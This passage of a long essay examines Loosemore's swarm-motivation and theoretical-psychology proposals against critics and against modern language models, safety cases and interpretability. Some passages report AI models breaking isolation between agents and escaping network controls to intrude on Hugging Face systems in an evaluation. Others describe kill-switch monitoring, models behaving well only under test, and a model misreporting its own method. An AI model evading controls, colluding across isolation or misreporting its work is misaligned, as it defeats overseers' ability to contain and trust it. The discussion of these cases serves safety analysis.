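By 2014 Loosemore had an alternative to proof. His paper takes its title from a scenario by the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thought people believed such stories because they imagined a logical AI with an explicitly stated goal and a number to maximise. He proposed a "swarm relaxation intelligence" instead. Most of its units have no clear meaning of their own, and each contains active machinery. The units keep adjusting their states to satisfy, as far as possible, a large number of weak constraints between them. The machine's motives work the same way, so no single faulty statement could ruin everything.

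Suppose that 100 considerations each count a little for or against a plan. The drip does well on a few, such as how much pleasure people report. It does badly on many others, because people struggle, their families protest and the programmers object. A faulty measure of pleasure would be only one consideration among the 100. If each consideration independently had a 10 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way, the chance that more than half did would be less than one in 10²⁴.

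Loosemore had made a similar argument in 2011, in a mailing-list message titled *Safety of human-like motivation systems*. He thought a cosmic ray hitting the machine's motivation module was about as likely to give it new, violent motives as one hitting a person was to give them a working third arm. As evidence that such minds are possible, he pointed to the about seven billion that already existed in people, and he noted that nobody had built even one logical AGI.

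The calculation assumes that the constraints are independent. A machine that learns all its constraints from the same experience could get most of them wrong because of one misunderstanding. If there is a 1 per cent chance of that, adding more constraints will never bring the risk below 1 per cent.

Loosemore's proposal is also hard to reconcile with his own argument. He described the units of a swarm as having the kind of internal machinery that makes their combinations unpredictable, and then predicted that the combination would be stable. He could base this prediction on observing people instead of deriving it from the design, but he did not want to copy people exactly. In 2011 he proposed to keep the stability of human motives and leave out selfishness and aggression. The researcher in his concept-builder story also leaves out parts of the human design that seem undesirable, and the result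 never works. People are also imperfect evidence of stability, since addiction and power can change what someone cares about, and nobody has had the power of a superintelligence.

### Objections to Loosemore's proposal

Loosemore applied a second argument even to logical machines. An AI clever enough to be dangerous would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers told it that the drip came from a design error, it could ignore them only by treating its own conclusions as infallible, which would contradict what it knew. He predicted that a logical AGI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm. In the 2014 paper he wrote that it would make itself safe, but in the version he posted on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he wrote "(probably) safer".

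Yudkowsky answered, in a passage Loosemore quotes, that people imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code and kindly corrects it. A programmer could add code to check the AI's plans against what the programmers want, but the AI might satisfy that code by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore replied that a machine ordered to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain. This answers the example, but only by relying on an explicit rule that the machine always obeys, and Loosemore had wanted to do without such rules.

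Readers on LessWrong pointed out that knowing about a design error is different from wanting to correct it. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and many use contraception without feeling any contradiction. The programmers' protest is evidence of what they intended, but it will change the machine's plans only if the machine cares about their intentions. Loosemore needed to show that it would, but he assumed it.

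Another commenter thought that every design has some trap of this kind, including one in which many parts vote on what to do, because the machine might keep adding parts that vote to add more. A third reader of Loosemore's essay said that the drip was only an illustration, and that designers can probably prevent any particular disaster they think of but cannot list them all. The same reader acknowledged that Loosemore was making a broader claim, that some features of an AI would make it careful and benevolent in general. Experiments would be needed to show whether a swarm has those features, and Loosemore had no swarm to test in 2014.

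### Proofs that include a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guaranteeing an AI's safety with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it will not. As with the coins, the guarantee can hold even if nobody understands how the AI works.

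They argue that tests alone are not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. In another of their examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is a little generous, because it would take about three million miles without a failure to be 95 per cent confident. The inference also fails if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

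Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their answers is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model will really be safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With an *ε* of one in a million, this gives 99 per cent for 10,000 steps but only 37 per cent for a million, so a machine that runs for years needs an extremely good model. They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate models of the world. This shows that such models are possible, but not that people could read or check them.

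People are the hardest part of the world to model, since an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for every behaviour in a wide range instead of predicting which one will occur. Suppose a robot arm moves at no more than 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop, and nobody near it moves faster than 2 metres per second. The gap between the arm and a person can shrink by at most 1.5 metres while the arm is stopping. If the arm begins braking whenever someone comes within 2 metres, it will never hit anyone while moving, whatever people do within that speed limit.

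This works much less well for advice. Someone who reads a recipe for bread might burn down the kitchen, so if a proof had to cover every possible reaction, the AI could give almost no answers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. A designer could instead forbid only advice that the AI believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. The most demanding specification on their scale "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". They expected better automated theorem proving to make verification easier, and AI has since become far better at mathematics, but a theorem prover cannot check whether the specification matches what people meant.

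### Safety cases

AI companies have mostly collected evidence instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can include proofs, but can also rest on tests, monitoring and limits on what the system can reach. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to write safety cases. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

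In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of capability. Loosemore made a similar point to Yudkowsky 21 years earlier, and a safety case is a more organised form of Loosemore's "other indications".

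OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, explains what the company relies on instead of a proof. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI thinks nobody can yet prevent harm through alignment alone, meaning by making a model behave as its developers intend. It therefore adds isolation, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and constant monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

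These layers, like Loosemore's weak constraints, help most when they fail independently, but in July 2026 one weakness defeated two barriers during an internal security evaluation of OpenAI's models. The models used an internal service for software packages both to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from one another and to get past the controls separating them from the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

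In September a model got out again, through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, this control acts on the systems that run the models, so it works whatever code a researcher has written, and output also stops if the control fails. Like the program with the coins, the design puts a simple external limit on something engineers cannot predict, but it limits what a model can do rather than its goals, which Wilson wanted to limit.

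*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* proposes an easier target than Wilson's. An AI that follows instructions safely does not need perfect values as long as it firmly rejects options for going rogue, which leaves much more room for error. Companies can test for such refusals. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI brings in researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models' alignment independently. However, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that tests have trouble ruling out a system that can recognise when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

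## The proposed remedy: experiments on whole families of models

Loosemore also wanted AGI researchers to centre their work on tests instead of working back from the behaviour they wanted. In October 2005 Loosemore described to SL4 software that would let non-hackers quickly build large numbers of artificial minds. In one week, a researcher would make 100 designs with different local mechanisms, give them all the same data about their surroundings, and compare how they worked inside and how they behaved. The next week the researcher would start on another 100.

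In his 2007 chapter, he called this approach theoretical psychology. The name is a little misleading, because most of the experiments would be on programs, not people. Researchers would try to find out which kinds of mechanism go with which kinds of global behaviour, so even a failed design could be informative.

The 2013 manifesto adapted the idea for cognitive scientists and added two terms. A generator is a model with some parts left open, and filling them in different ways produces a large set of models. A framework is a first draft of a theory of the whole mind, and it organises the generators. Researchers would then look for models that fit together, a process Loosemore called constraint relaxation.

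For example, suppose that the best model of reading accounts for 95 per cent of the experiments on reading and the second best for 90 per cent, while the figures for speech are 94 and 91 per cent. The two best models may store words in incompatible ways, while the two second-best models store them in the same way. A researcher who has kept all four can choose the second-best models and try to improve them together, whereas keeping only the best two would leave no way to combine them into one theory.

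### One round of experiments

A word-recognition network that the manifesto cites shows what a round of this research might involve. *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) describes a network with a node for each letter in each of four positions and one for each of 1,179 four-letter words. Every node has a level of activation. An active letter excites the words that have it in that position and inhibits the other words. Active words inhibit one another and excite their own letters.

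A generator could vary four things: how strongly letters inhibit words, how strongly words inhibit one another, whether words send anything back to letters, and whether the network's answer comes from the letter nodes or the word nodes. Five settings for each strength and two for each of the other choices would give 100 models. The researcher could show each model real words such as CAVE, pronounceable non-words such as MAVE, and single letters.

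Suppose that each matching letter excites a word by 0.07, the value in the original model. When the network sees MAVE, the node for "have" gets 3 × 0.07 from the letters it shares and loses one dose of inhibition for the letter it does not. While the four letters are equally active, the strength of that inhibition determines which words get any net excitation:

| Letter-to-word inhibition | Letters a word must share with the string |
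|---|---|
| below 0.023 | at least 1 |
| 0.023 to 0.07 | at least 2 |
| 0.07 to 0.21 | at least 3 |
| above 0.21 | all 4 |

At settings above 0.21, MAVE excites no words, so the word nodes can't reinforce its letters. But people see letters better in strings like MAVE than alone, so the researcher would drop those settings and vary something else in the next round.

This much can be worked out with arithmetic. The experiments are needed for the next stage, in which the words compete and strengthen their letters, which then strengthen the words. McClelland and Rumelhart wrote that their model was not "susceptible to a simple intuitive or even mathematical analysis" and relied on simulations.

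For a network this small, testing 100 models a week was nearly possible even then. A trial took 15 to 30 seconds on their faster computer, and one of their tests used 640 trials. Running that test on 100 models would have taken 11 to 22 days.

### The connectionist precedent

Loosemore wrote in the summary of his 2007 chapter that researchers had tried something similar a few times, with results that were "both impressive and quick to arrive". His main precedent was the connectionist research of the 1980s, which modelled mental abilities with networks of simple, neuron-like units. McClelland and Rumelhart's model was one of the early successes.

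They wanted to explain a puzzle about reading. In 1969 Reicher briefly showed participants a string of letters, covered it with a pattern, and asked which of two letters had been in a certain position. After WORK, for instance, the choice might be between K and D. Both make a word, so knowing English did not help participants guess. They still identified letters in words more accurately than letters shown alone.

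McClelland and Rumelhart first settled on the network's general plan, borrowing from earlier models and keeping to what simple neural circuits could do. They then made an "extended search" for a single set of values that would reproduce the results of many experiments. Only two values could change between experiments: the chance of detecting each visual feature and the timing of the covering pattern. To narrow the search, they gave all connections of the same type the same strength. They also tried reading the network's answers from its word nodes as well as its letter nodes, but dropped this because the letter nodes alone did equally well.

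The model fitted the results well. In one experiment, people chose the correct letter 80 per cent of the time when it was in a word, 78 per cent when it was in a pronounceable made-up word and 66 per cent when it appeared alone. The model scored 80, 78 and 67 per cent. The fit was worse for dim displays, where words gave people an advantage of 5 percentage points and gave the model 10. The model has no rules of pronunciation. The letters in the made-up word MAVE gain an advantage because they partly activate 16 real words, including "have" and "gave", which send excitation back to the letters.

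Some of the model's behaviour surprised its makers. When the model is given MAVE, the node for "save" starts out less active than the node for "move", because "save" is a rarer word, but soon overtakes it. This happens because several words share the letters A, V and E with "save" and strengthen one another by strengthening those letters, while no other word in the network shares M, V and E with "move". McClelland and Rumelhart named this the gang effect. They discovered it by running the model, but could then explain it in a few sentences.

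The model also predicted the results of experiments that nobody had done. Rumelhart and McClelland (1982), in Part 2 of *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, reported that how well people saw the target letter depended on when the surrounding letters appeared and for how long, as the model implied. The search had therefore done more than adjust numbers to fit old data.

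This is quite close to what Loosemore recommended. The researchers chose plausible local mechanisms, could not derive their combined effect, and learned a good deal by running them. But they were trying to get one model to work, and said little about the versions that failed. They gave only partial answers to what they called the "extremely complex questions" of how far their results depended on the values they had chosen, though in theoretical psychology those answers would have been the main result.

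Their account does not support the claim about speed either, since they described fitting the model as "a lengthy process". The finished network also recognises only four-letter words and never learns new ones, so it lacks development, one of the four features that Loosemore thought made minds so hard to design.

Connectionism as a whole did advance quickly. By 1986 Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues had published two volumes of models and theory. In the same year Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known. But backpropagation was derived using calculus, so nobody had to find it by comparing hundreds of mechanisms. The decade is good evidence for building and running networks, but weaker evidence that systematically varying their mechanisms brings quick results.

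### Staying close to the human mind

Even a small network has far too many versions for anyone to try them all. McClelland and Rumelhart listed seven connection strengths. If each could take ten values, there would be ten million combinations, and testing 100 a week would take about 1,900 years. A general intelligence would have many more values to set, and researchers would also have to vary its basic design.

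Loosemore's main way of shrinking the search was to stay close to the human design, which evolution had already found. He told the agi list that he separated decisions about the general framework from decisions about how to implement it, and put off the implementation decisions for as long as he could. For example, a designer might decide on the first day to give every fact one number for how true it is and another for how reliable that estimate is. Loosemore worried that such a choice, though it looks harmless in a small system, might rule out every design that would work at full scale, and that no later adjustment could then rescue the project.

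Copying people also lets researchers measure partial success, which may be more useful than the head start from evolution. McClelland and Rumelhart could see that their model gave words too large an advantage on dim displays, and by how much. Someone trying to build an intelligence unlike ours has no such figures to aim at until the machine does something intelligent.

A good score can still be misleading, because at least one rival model of word recognition, with a different mechanism, also came close to the results of several experiments. Loosemore could say that this is why researchers should keep whole families of models instead of picking a winner. But if very different mechanisms fit the same data, a model can match people closely in the laboratory without being close to the human design. A program that makes the same mistakes as people with briefly flashed letters may also be no nearer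 to general intelligence than one that reads them perfectly.

### Wilson's objections

Wilson replied to the 2005 proposal twice on the day he read it. He objected mainly to the pace. One person working a 40-hour week would have 24 minutes for each of the 100 designs. Designs made that quickly would have to be either very simple to describe, and the search would then sample the possibilities thinly, or very similar to one another, and it would cover them slowly. He agreed that the plan might work if intelligence came in separate modules and researchers already had all of them and needed only to find the right way to connect them. But most of the hard work would then have gone into the modules.

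Wilson also thought the software would be too general to help. Loosemore had said that people could use it to build logic-based systems too. Wilson answered that a tool able to express any design is just a programming language and contributes nothing to the mind itself. The 2013 generators partly avoid this objection, because each commits researchers to certain mechanisms and leaves only some questions open.

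Wilson also disputed that the approach was new. He wrote that people had been "hacking about" with mixtures of local mechanisms for at least twenty years, and gave as examples John Holland's classifier systems, in which simple rules compete and evolve, and Boicho Kokinov's models of analogy. Loosemore could fairly reply that building one such system, or even a series of them, is different from comparing hundreds on the same data. But Wilson's examples weaken the suggestion that AI had stalled because nobody was willing to experiment.

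Loosemore wanted to test motives in the same way. He would give small artificial minds different systems of motivation and emotion, put them in simple virtual worlds, and see whether they cooperated and how they reacted to threats. He hoped to follow their "thoughts" and spot early signs of breakdown. Wilson found the experiments reasonable enough to compare with ones Goertzel favoured, but called the plan "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". He did not believe that anyone could find a stable, friendly set of motives by trial and error, or that results from small minds would carry over to a powerful one. Loosemore's own argument partly supports that last doubt, because he had warned that the effects of complexity can stay hidden until a system reaches full scale.

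### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel accepted that minds are complex systems. In *From Complexity to Creativity* he had described thoughts and perceptions as attractors, the patterns that a changing system settles into. With Novamente, though, he chose a design first and planned to tune it afterwards. In an agi list exchange that fellow member James Ratcliff quoted in a reply, Goertzel agreed that people probably could not set all the parameters of an AGI from outside, and he expected the system to tune itself.

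This raises the question of what tunes the tuner. Goertzel answered that each component needs a tuner only a little less complex than itself, so a chain of tuners can end in something simple. If complexity meant the number of parameters and each tuner had half as many as the component it tuned, a component with a million parameters would need a chain of 20 tuners, and the last would have about one parameter for a person to set. The trained cellular automata described earlier needed much less than this, since a fairly simple procedure adjusted all 8,000 of their weights. Goertzel claimed that Novamente relied on similar logic in many places, but not that it was literally such a chain or that every complex system can be tuned this way. He admitted that he had no proof, and pointed out that Loosemore had none either.

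Loosemore did not object to machines that adapt themselves, but he thought their designers would have to keep testing different mechanisms at the same time. He asked Goertzel's supporters to imagine a system that stores a truth value with every statement, such as 0.9 for "I like cats", and to suppose that this design stops working as the system grows. In his example, the only designs that work store no truth values. They calculate one when they need it, from many connected symbols whose own numbers have no meaning anyone can state. Adjusting the first system's parameters would never make it discard its stored truth values and rebuild itself like the second.

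Ratcliff thought the two systems were more alike than they looked. He said that in practice the 0.9 would itself be a temporary result, calculated from other facts such as "I said I like cats", at 1.0, and "I like Rosemary (a cat)", at 0.8. Both systems would have to revise it when given a fact about a disliked cat, and both would need tuning. He added that nobody had shown whether either kind could grow into an AGI.

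Loosemore was right that tuning cannot add a mechanism the designers left out, but it can remove one. McClelland and Rumelhart allowed letters to inhibit one another and words to inhibit letters, then set both strengths to zero, which in effect deleted those connections. How much tuning can change therefore depends on how many possibilities the designers included at the start.

Loosemore's generators also vary only what their designers have left open. If every working mind depends on some mechanism with no visible purpose, as in the concept-builder story, the designer of a generator has no more reason to include it than Goertzel had. A broader generator is more likely to include the mechanism by luck, but it takes longer to search. One member of the list who had read the detailed plans for Novamente thought that Goertzel could meet Loosemore's complaints with moderate changes, and that the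 two men were more interested in being different than in working together.

Loosemore did not get far enough to show which of them was right. When a reader on LessWrong dismissed his views, he cited the 2007 chapter and the manifesto as his published case. The manifesto proposes a framework based on a generalised form of connectionism, but says that researchers need a new class of software tools to put the method into practice. Loosemore had described such a tool to SL4 eight years before the manifesto, and he seems never to have published results from one. In 2005 he had dismissed the friendly AI research that Wilson was defending as "armchair speculation", but by 2013 Wilson could have made the same criticism of theoretical psychology.

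## What neural networks trained since 2012 show about the argument

In a 2008 reply to the blogger who had reviewed his chapter, Loosemore predicted that AI researchers would "run around in circles" if he was right and they ignored him. They would take up new approaches and drop them when they got stuck, make small advances in particular areas without ever combining them, and get almost nowhere with general learning. He said the field had already spent fifty years this way.

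This claim, unlike most of Loosemore's, can be checked against events, and its main part was wrong. Wang describes the AI that developed after the 1970s as many loosely related subfields without a common foundation. In 2008, translation, summarising, answering questions and writing programs each had their own methods. A single language model now does all of them. Engineers trained one network on text that happened to cover all these subfields, without anyone joining the subfields together.

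METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can finish, counted in the time skilled people need. In March 2025 the best models had an even chance of finishing tasks, mostly in software, that take a person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move these figures by a factor of 2.3 either way. The same error could put the new figure as low as 12 hours, which is still far beyond any program of 2008, or as high as 62.

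The models do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Loosemore could call this mollycoddling again. He could add that engineers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so its parts no longer develop while people use it. Wang thinks any announcement of AGI's arrival is a personal opinion, because researchers do not agree on what the term means. Loosemore could therefore still deny that anyone has built an AGI, though he could not say that general learning has made little progress.

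### What the new record does to the argument from failure

In the earlier example, someone who began by giving Loosemore an even chance of being right raised that to 60 per cent after considering AI's first fifty years. Suppose the same person thinks that progress on the present scale by 2026 had a 5 per cent chance of happening if Loosemore was right and a 30 per cent chance if he was wrong. They should then lower their estimate from 60 per cent to 20.

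The figure of 5 per cent is based on the assumption that researchers kept using the method he attacked. If they switched to one that he would have expected to do better, their progress is much weaker evidence of whether he was right.

There is also evidence that the early attempts failed because computers were too slow. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its five best guesses missed the right label 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry in that year's competition. They trained it on two gaming graphics processors, using backpropagation, which Hinton had helped popularise 26 years earlier. Researchers in the 1980s had the main idea but lacked the computing power and the photographs. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General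 Intelligence?*, also credits hardware developed for games with removing the bottleneck.

### How training sets the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a bank of artificial neurons changes each list separately. Finally, the network scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The weights determine what happens at each step. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

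The engineers write the global target as a single number, the loss. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that really came next, the loss is

−ln *p*

Suppose the network, predicting the last word of "The cat sat on the mat", gives 50 per cent to "sofa", 30 per cent to "floor" and 20 per cent to "mat". The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's score, found by calculus, is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. The slopes are therefore 0.5 for "sofa", 0.3 for "floor" and −0.8 for "mat". Subtracting each slope from its score raises the probability of "mat" to 46 per cent and lowers the loss to 0.78.

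Real training changes the scores only by changing the network's weights. It works backwards from the scores to find the slope of the loss for each weight, as in the training of neural cellular automata, then changes each weight slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this on other passages, over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about cats into the network, but both help lower the loss, so training tends to put something with the same effect into the weights.

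Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and after that they use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checking program or another model scores each one. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the average score is 0.25. A right attempt is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one 0.25 below it, and training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to that difference. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from those attempts.

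This second stage looks like the hopeless search in Loosemore's concept-builder story, where a near miss is no better than any other failure. If a problem requires 20 correct yes-or-no decisions, a program that guesses will succeed about once in a million attempts. A model that gets each decision right 90 per cent of the time will succeed in 12 per cent of its attempts, or about two in every 16. The first stage of training, in which near misses count, makes the second possible.

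*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how much depends on that starting point. Its small models play games in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When 1 in 23 of the decisions in the original training text was a switch, the model learned to switch in 9 runs out of 10, and reinforcement learning closed 83 per cent of the gap to perfect play. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the habit of using the key. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its chance of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because it had learned to switch elsewhere.

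### Whether this is design or search

The engineers work from the top down in the sense that they start from the global behaviour they want. They express that behaviour as a loss and use calculus to work out how to adjust each weight to reduce it. This gives them a way to improve the network, but not a design for its mechanisms. Those form during training, and the engineers have to study them afterwards like anyone else.

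"Search" does not fit perfectly either. Bennett uses the word for methods that construct a solution step by step within given rules, as a route planner does, and calls the training of networks "approximation", though he grants that any problem can be framed as a search. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, combined the two, searching through possible moves and using networks to estimate which were promising. The plainest description of gradient descent is a search that calculates which direction to move at each step, which an evolutionary program does not do.

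Much of this supports Loosemore. The hand-designed minds of 2008 did not achieve general intelligence. Bennett lists NARS and Goertzel's current system, Hyperon, among the projects still going, but says that scaled-up approximation dominates the field. Engineers also found much of the networks' general design by trial and error. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, compared several versions of its neuron layers. Some did better than the standard one, and he offered no explanation, attributing their success to "divine benevolence". Trying different local mechanisms and comparing the results is roughly what Loosemore had recommended.

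He was also right to separate the description of good reasoning from the machinery that produces it. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies, a target a Bayesian would approve of, but none of the layers of attention and neurons that meet it has to apply Bayes's theorem. Yudkowsky's comparison with lift still holds too, because the loss measures the result without specifying the machine. But his hope of understanding everything in advance fared badly. Wilson's fear that people might build an AI through "emergence" and enough computing power was a better forecast than Loosemore's.

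Other evidence counts against Loosemore. He thought the safest course was to stay close to the human cognitive system, which the builders of language models did not do. Wang sorts AGI projects by the aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce, and puts ChatGPT under behaviour, not structure. Loosemore might answer that the models do borrow from people, since people wrote the training text. But the text records what people did, not the mechanisms that produced it. Getting from that record to a working mechanism is the inverse problem, which he had said nobody could solve for a mind. The mechanisms that training finds need not be the human ones, which makes the problem easier than the one psychologists face, but an AI builder only needs some mechanism that works.

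He also thought that someone who began with a tidy design would have to go through a catalogue of all possible mechanisms to find what was missing. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and if each could take only two values, the number of combinations would have more than 50 billion digits. Training never goes through them all. It reached a useful combination by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduced the loss, which works because in practice a slightly better set of weights usually gives a slightly lower loss. Nobody had proved that this would work for language, and the known theorems about hard learning problems did not settle whether it would.

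The answer to the calculation above depends on what Loosemore was attacking. If he was attacking the practice of deriving a mind's mechanisms on paper, his argument is mostly unaffected, since the field succeeded after giving up that practice. If he was attacking any attempt to start from the wanted behaviour, he was wrong. His statements support both readings. In the 2007 chapter he attacks derivation, and in the April 2008 essay he casts doubt on any attempt to make tangled parts conform to a behaviour chosen in advance.

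### Looking for mechanisms that make no sense

Loosemore also thought that a working mind might depend on a few mechanisms with no meaning at the high level, like those in the concept-builder story. He told the blogger that nobody would ever explain why these "funky mechanisms" work. Researchers can read every weight in a trained network, so they can look for such mechanisms there.

Some of the mechanisms found in trained networks are strange but understandable. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the size of the answer. Another determines that it ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. No engineer chose the two-path method, but it takes only a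 few sentences to explain. The researchers said their technique gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so many of the others could involve stranger mechanisms.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90 per cent of the neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. When Cammarata restricted layers to very few neurons, the neurons stayed understandable instead of taking on unrelated functions. Africa calls the general conclusion a working hypothesis.

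The numbers are close to Loosemore's picture of a mind that is 99 per cent understandable and 1 per cent weird. But his argument requires the weird part to be essential, and a neuron may look arbitrary because it has little effect on what the network does. Researchers could test this by switching off the arbitrary-looking neurons in one trial and the same number of understandable ones in another, then comparing how much performance drops.

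A few unusually important values and weights inside language models are a better candidate for the funky mechanism. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported that a handful of the values inside language models can be 100,000 times as large as the others. These values stay nearly the same whatever the text is about, so they carry almost no information about it, yet setting them to zero ruins the model. Another group found that deleting a single weight, out of billions, could leave a model unable to produce sensible text. Nobody had designed or predicted either phenomenon, and both fit Loosemore's description very well.

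Researchers later found an explanation for the huge values. Each attention unit has to divide all of its attention among the earlier tokens, even when none of them is relevant. Many units learn to put the surplus on the first token, where it does little harm, and the huge values help them do this. In 2025 Zihan Qiu and colleagues, working with Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models with a small added gate that lets each unit reduce its own output. The surplus attention on the first token almost disappeared, the huge values shrank, and the models performed slightly better.

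The designers here could work out almost exactly what to replace the odd mechanism with once they knew its purpose, whereas the designer in the concept-builder story gets no clue from the missing ingredient's purpose. Loosemore was right that the odd mechanism was essential to the network that had it, but wrong, at least in this case, to think that every network had to need it or that nobody would be able to say what it was for. However, the engineers had a working model to take apart first, which he never had.

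### Scaling laws

Premise 1 says that some global regularities cannot be derived from the local rules. The best-known regularities of language models are scaling laws, which connect a model's loss to its size and the amount of text used to train it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

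Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. The first term estimates the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, had 280 billion weights and had learned from 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens needs a similar amount of computation, and the formula gives 1.94. Hoffmann's group built that model, called it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests.

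The designers used an equation to choose one machine over another before building it, much as an engineer chooses a beam from its bending moment. A scaling law also gives some protection against Loosemore's worry that a design might do well when small and fail quietly at full size. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

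But Hoffmann's group found the formula's constants by experiment, as Boyle found his gas law, rather than deriving them from the rule that adjusts the weights. Physicists and computer scientists have proposed reasons why the loss falls this way, but no theory lets an engineer calculate the constants for a new kind of network. Premise 1 therefore holds for scaling laws in its weakest sense, that nobody has a derivation yet, though Chinchilla's designers did not need one.

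### Emergent abilities

Most people want to know whether a model will be able to do a particular task, such as adding three-digit numbers, rather than what its loss will be. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that large models had and small ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

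The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the way people had marked the tests. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right:

| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

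In the bottom row alone, the ability seems to appear suddenly, but the values in the top row rise steadily. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, both all-or-nothing.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because a person who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct tokens out of ten. Predicting the bottom row also requires knowing in advance which test to watch, and the steady measure sometimes reverses direction. OpenAI reported that on one task, judging whether a past bet was wise, models had been getting worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

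David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025), in a paper on language models, think both sides were using the word "emergence" too loosely. They argue that, to a complexity scientist, a property is emergent if people can replace a great many details with a few higher-level variables and still describe what the system does, so a jump in a test score is not enough. They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving more and more problems with less and less effort.

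Their definition is nearly the opposite of Loosemore's. He looked for regularities that no theory connected to the parts, while they look for systems that have a good theory at the higher level. A system can meet both descriptions, as the traffic model and rule 146 do. Engineers need the higher-level theory more than they need a way to derive it from the weights. They have such a theory for the loss, but only pieces of one for particular abilities.

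### Behaviour that nobody asked for

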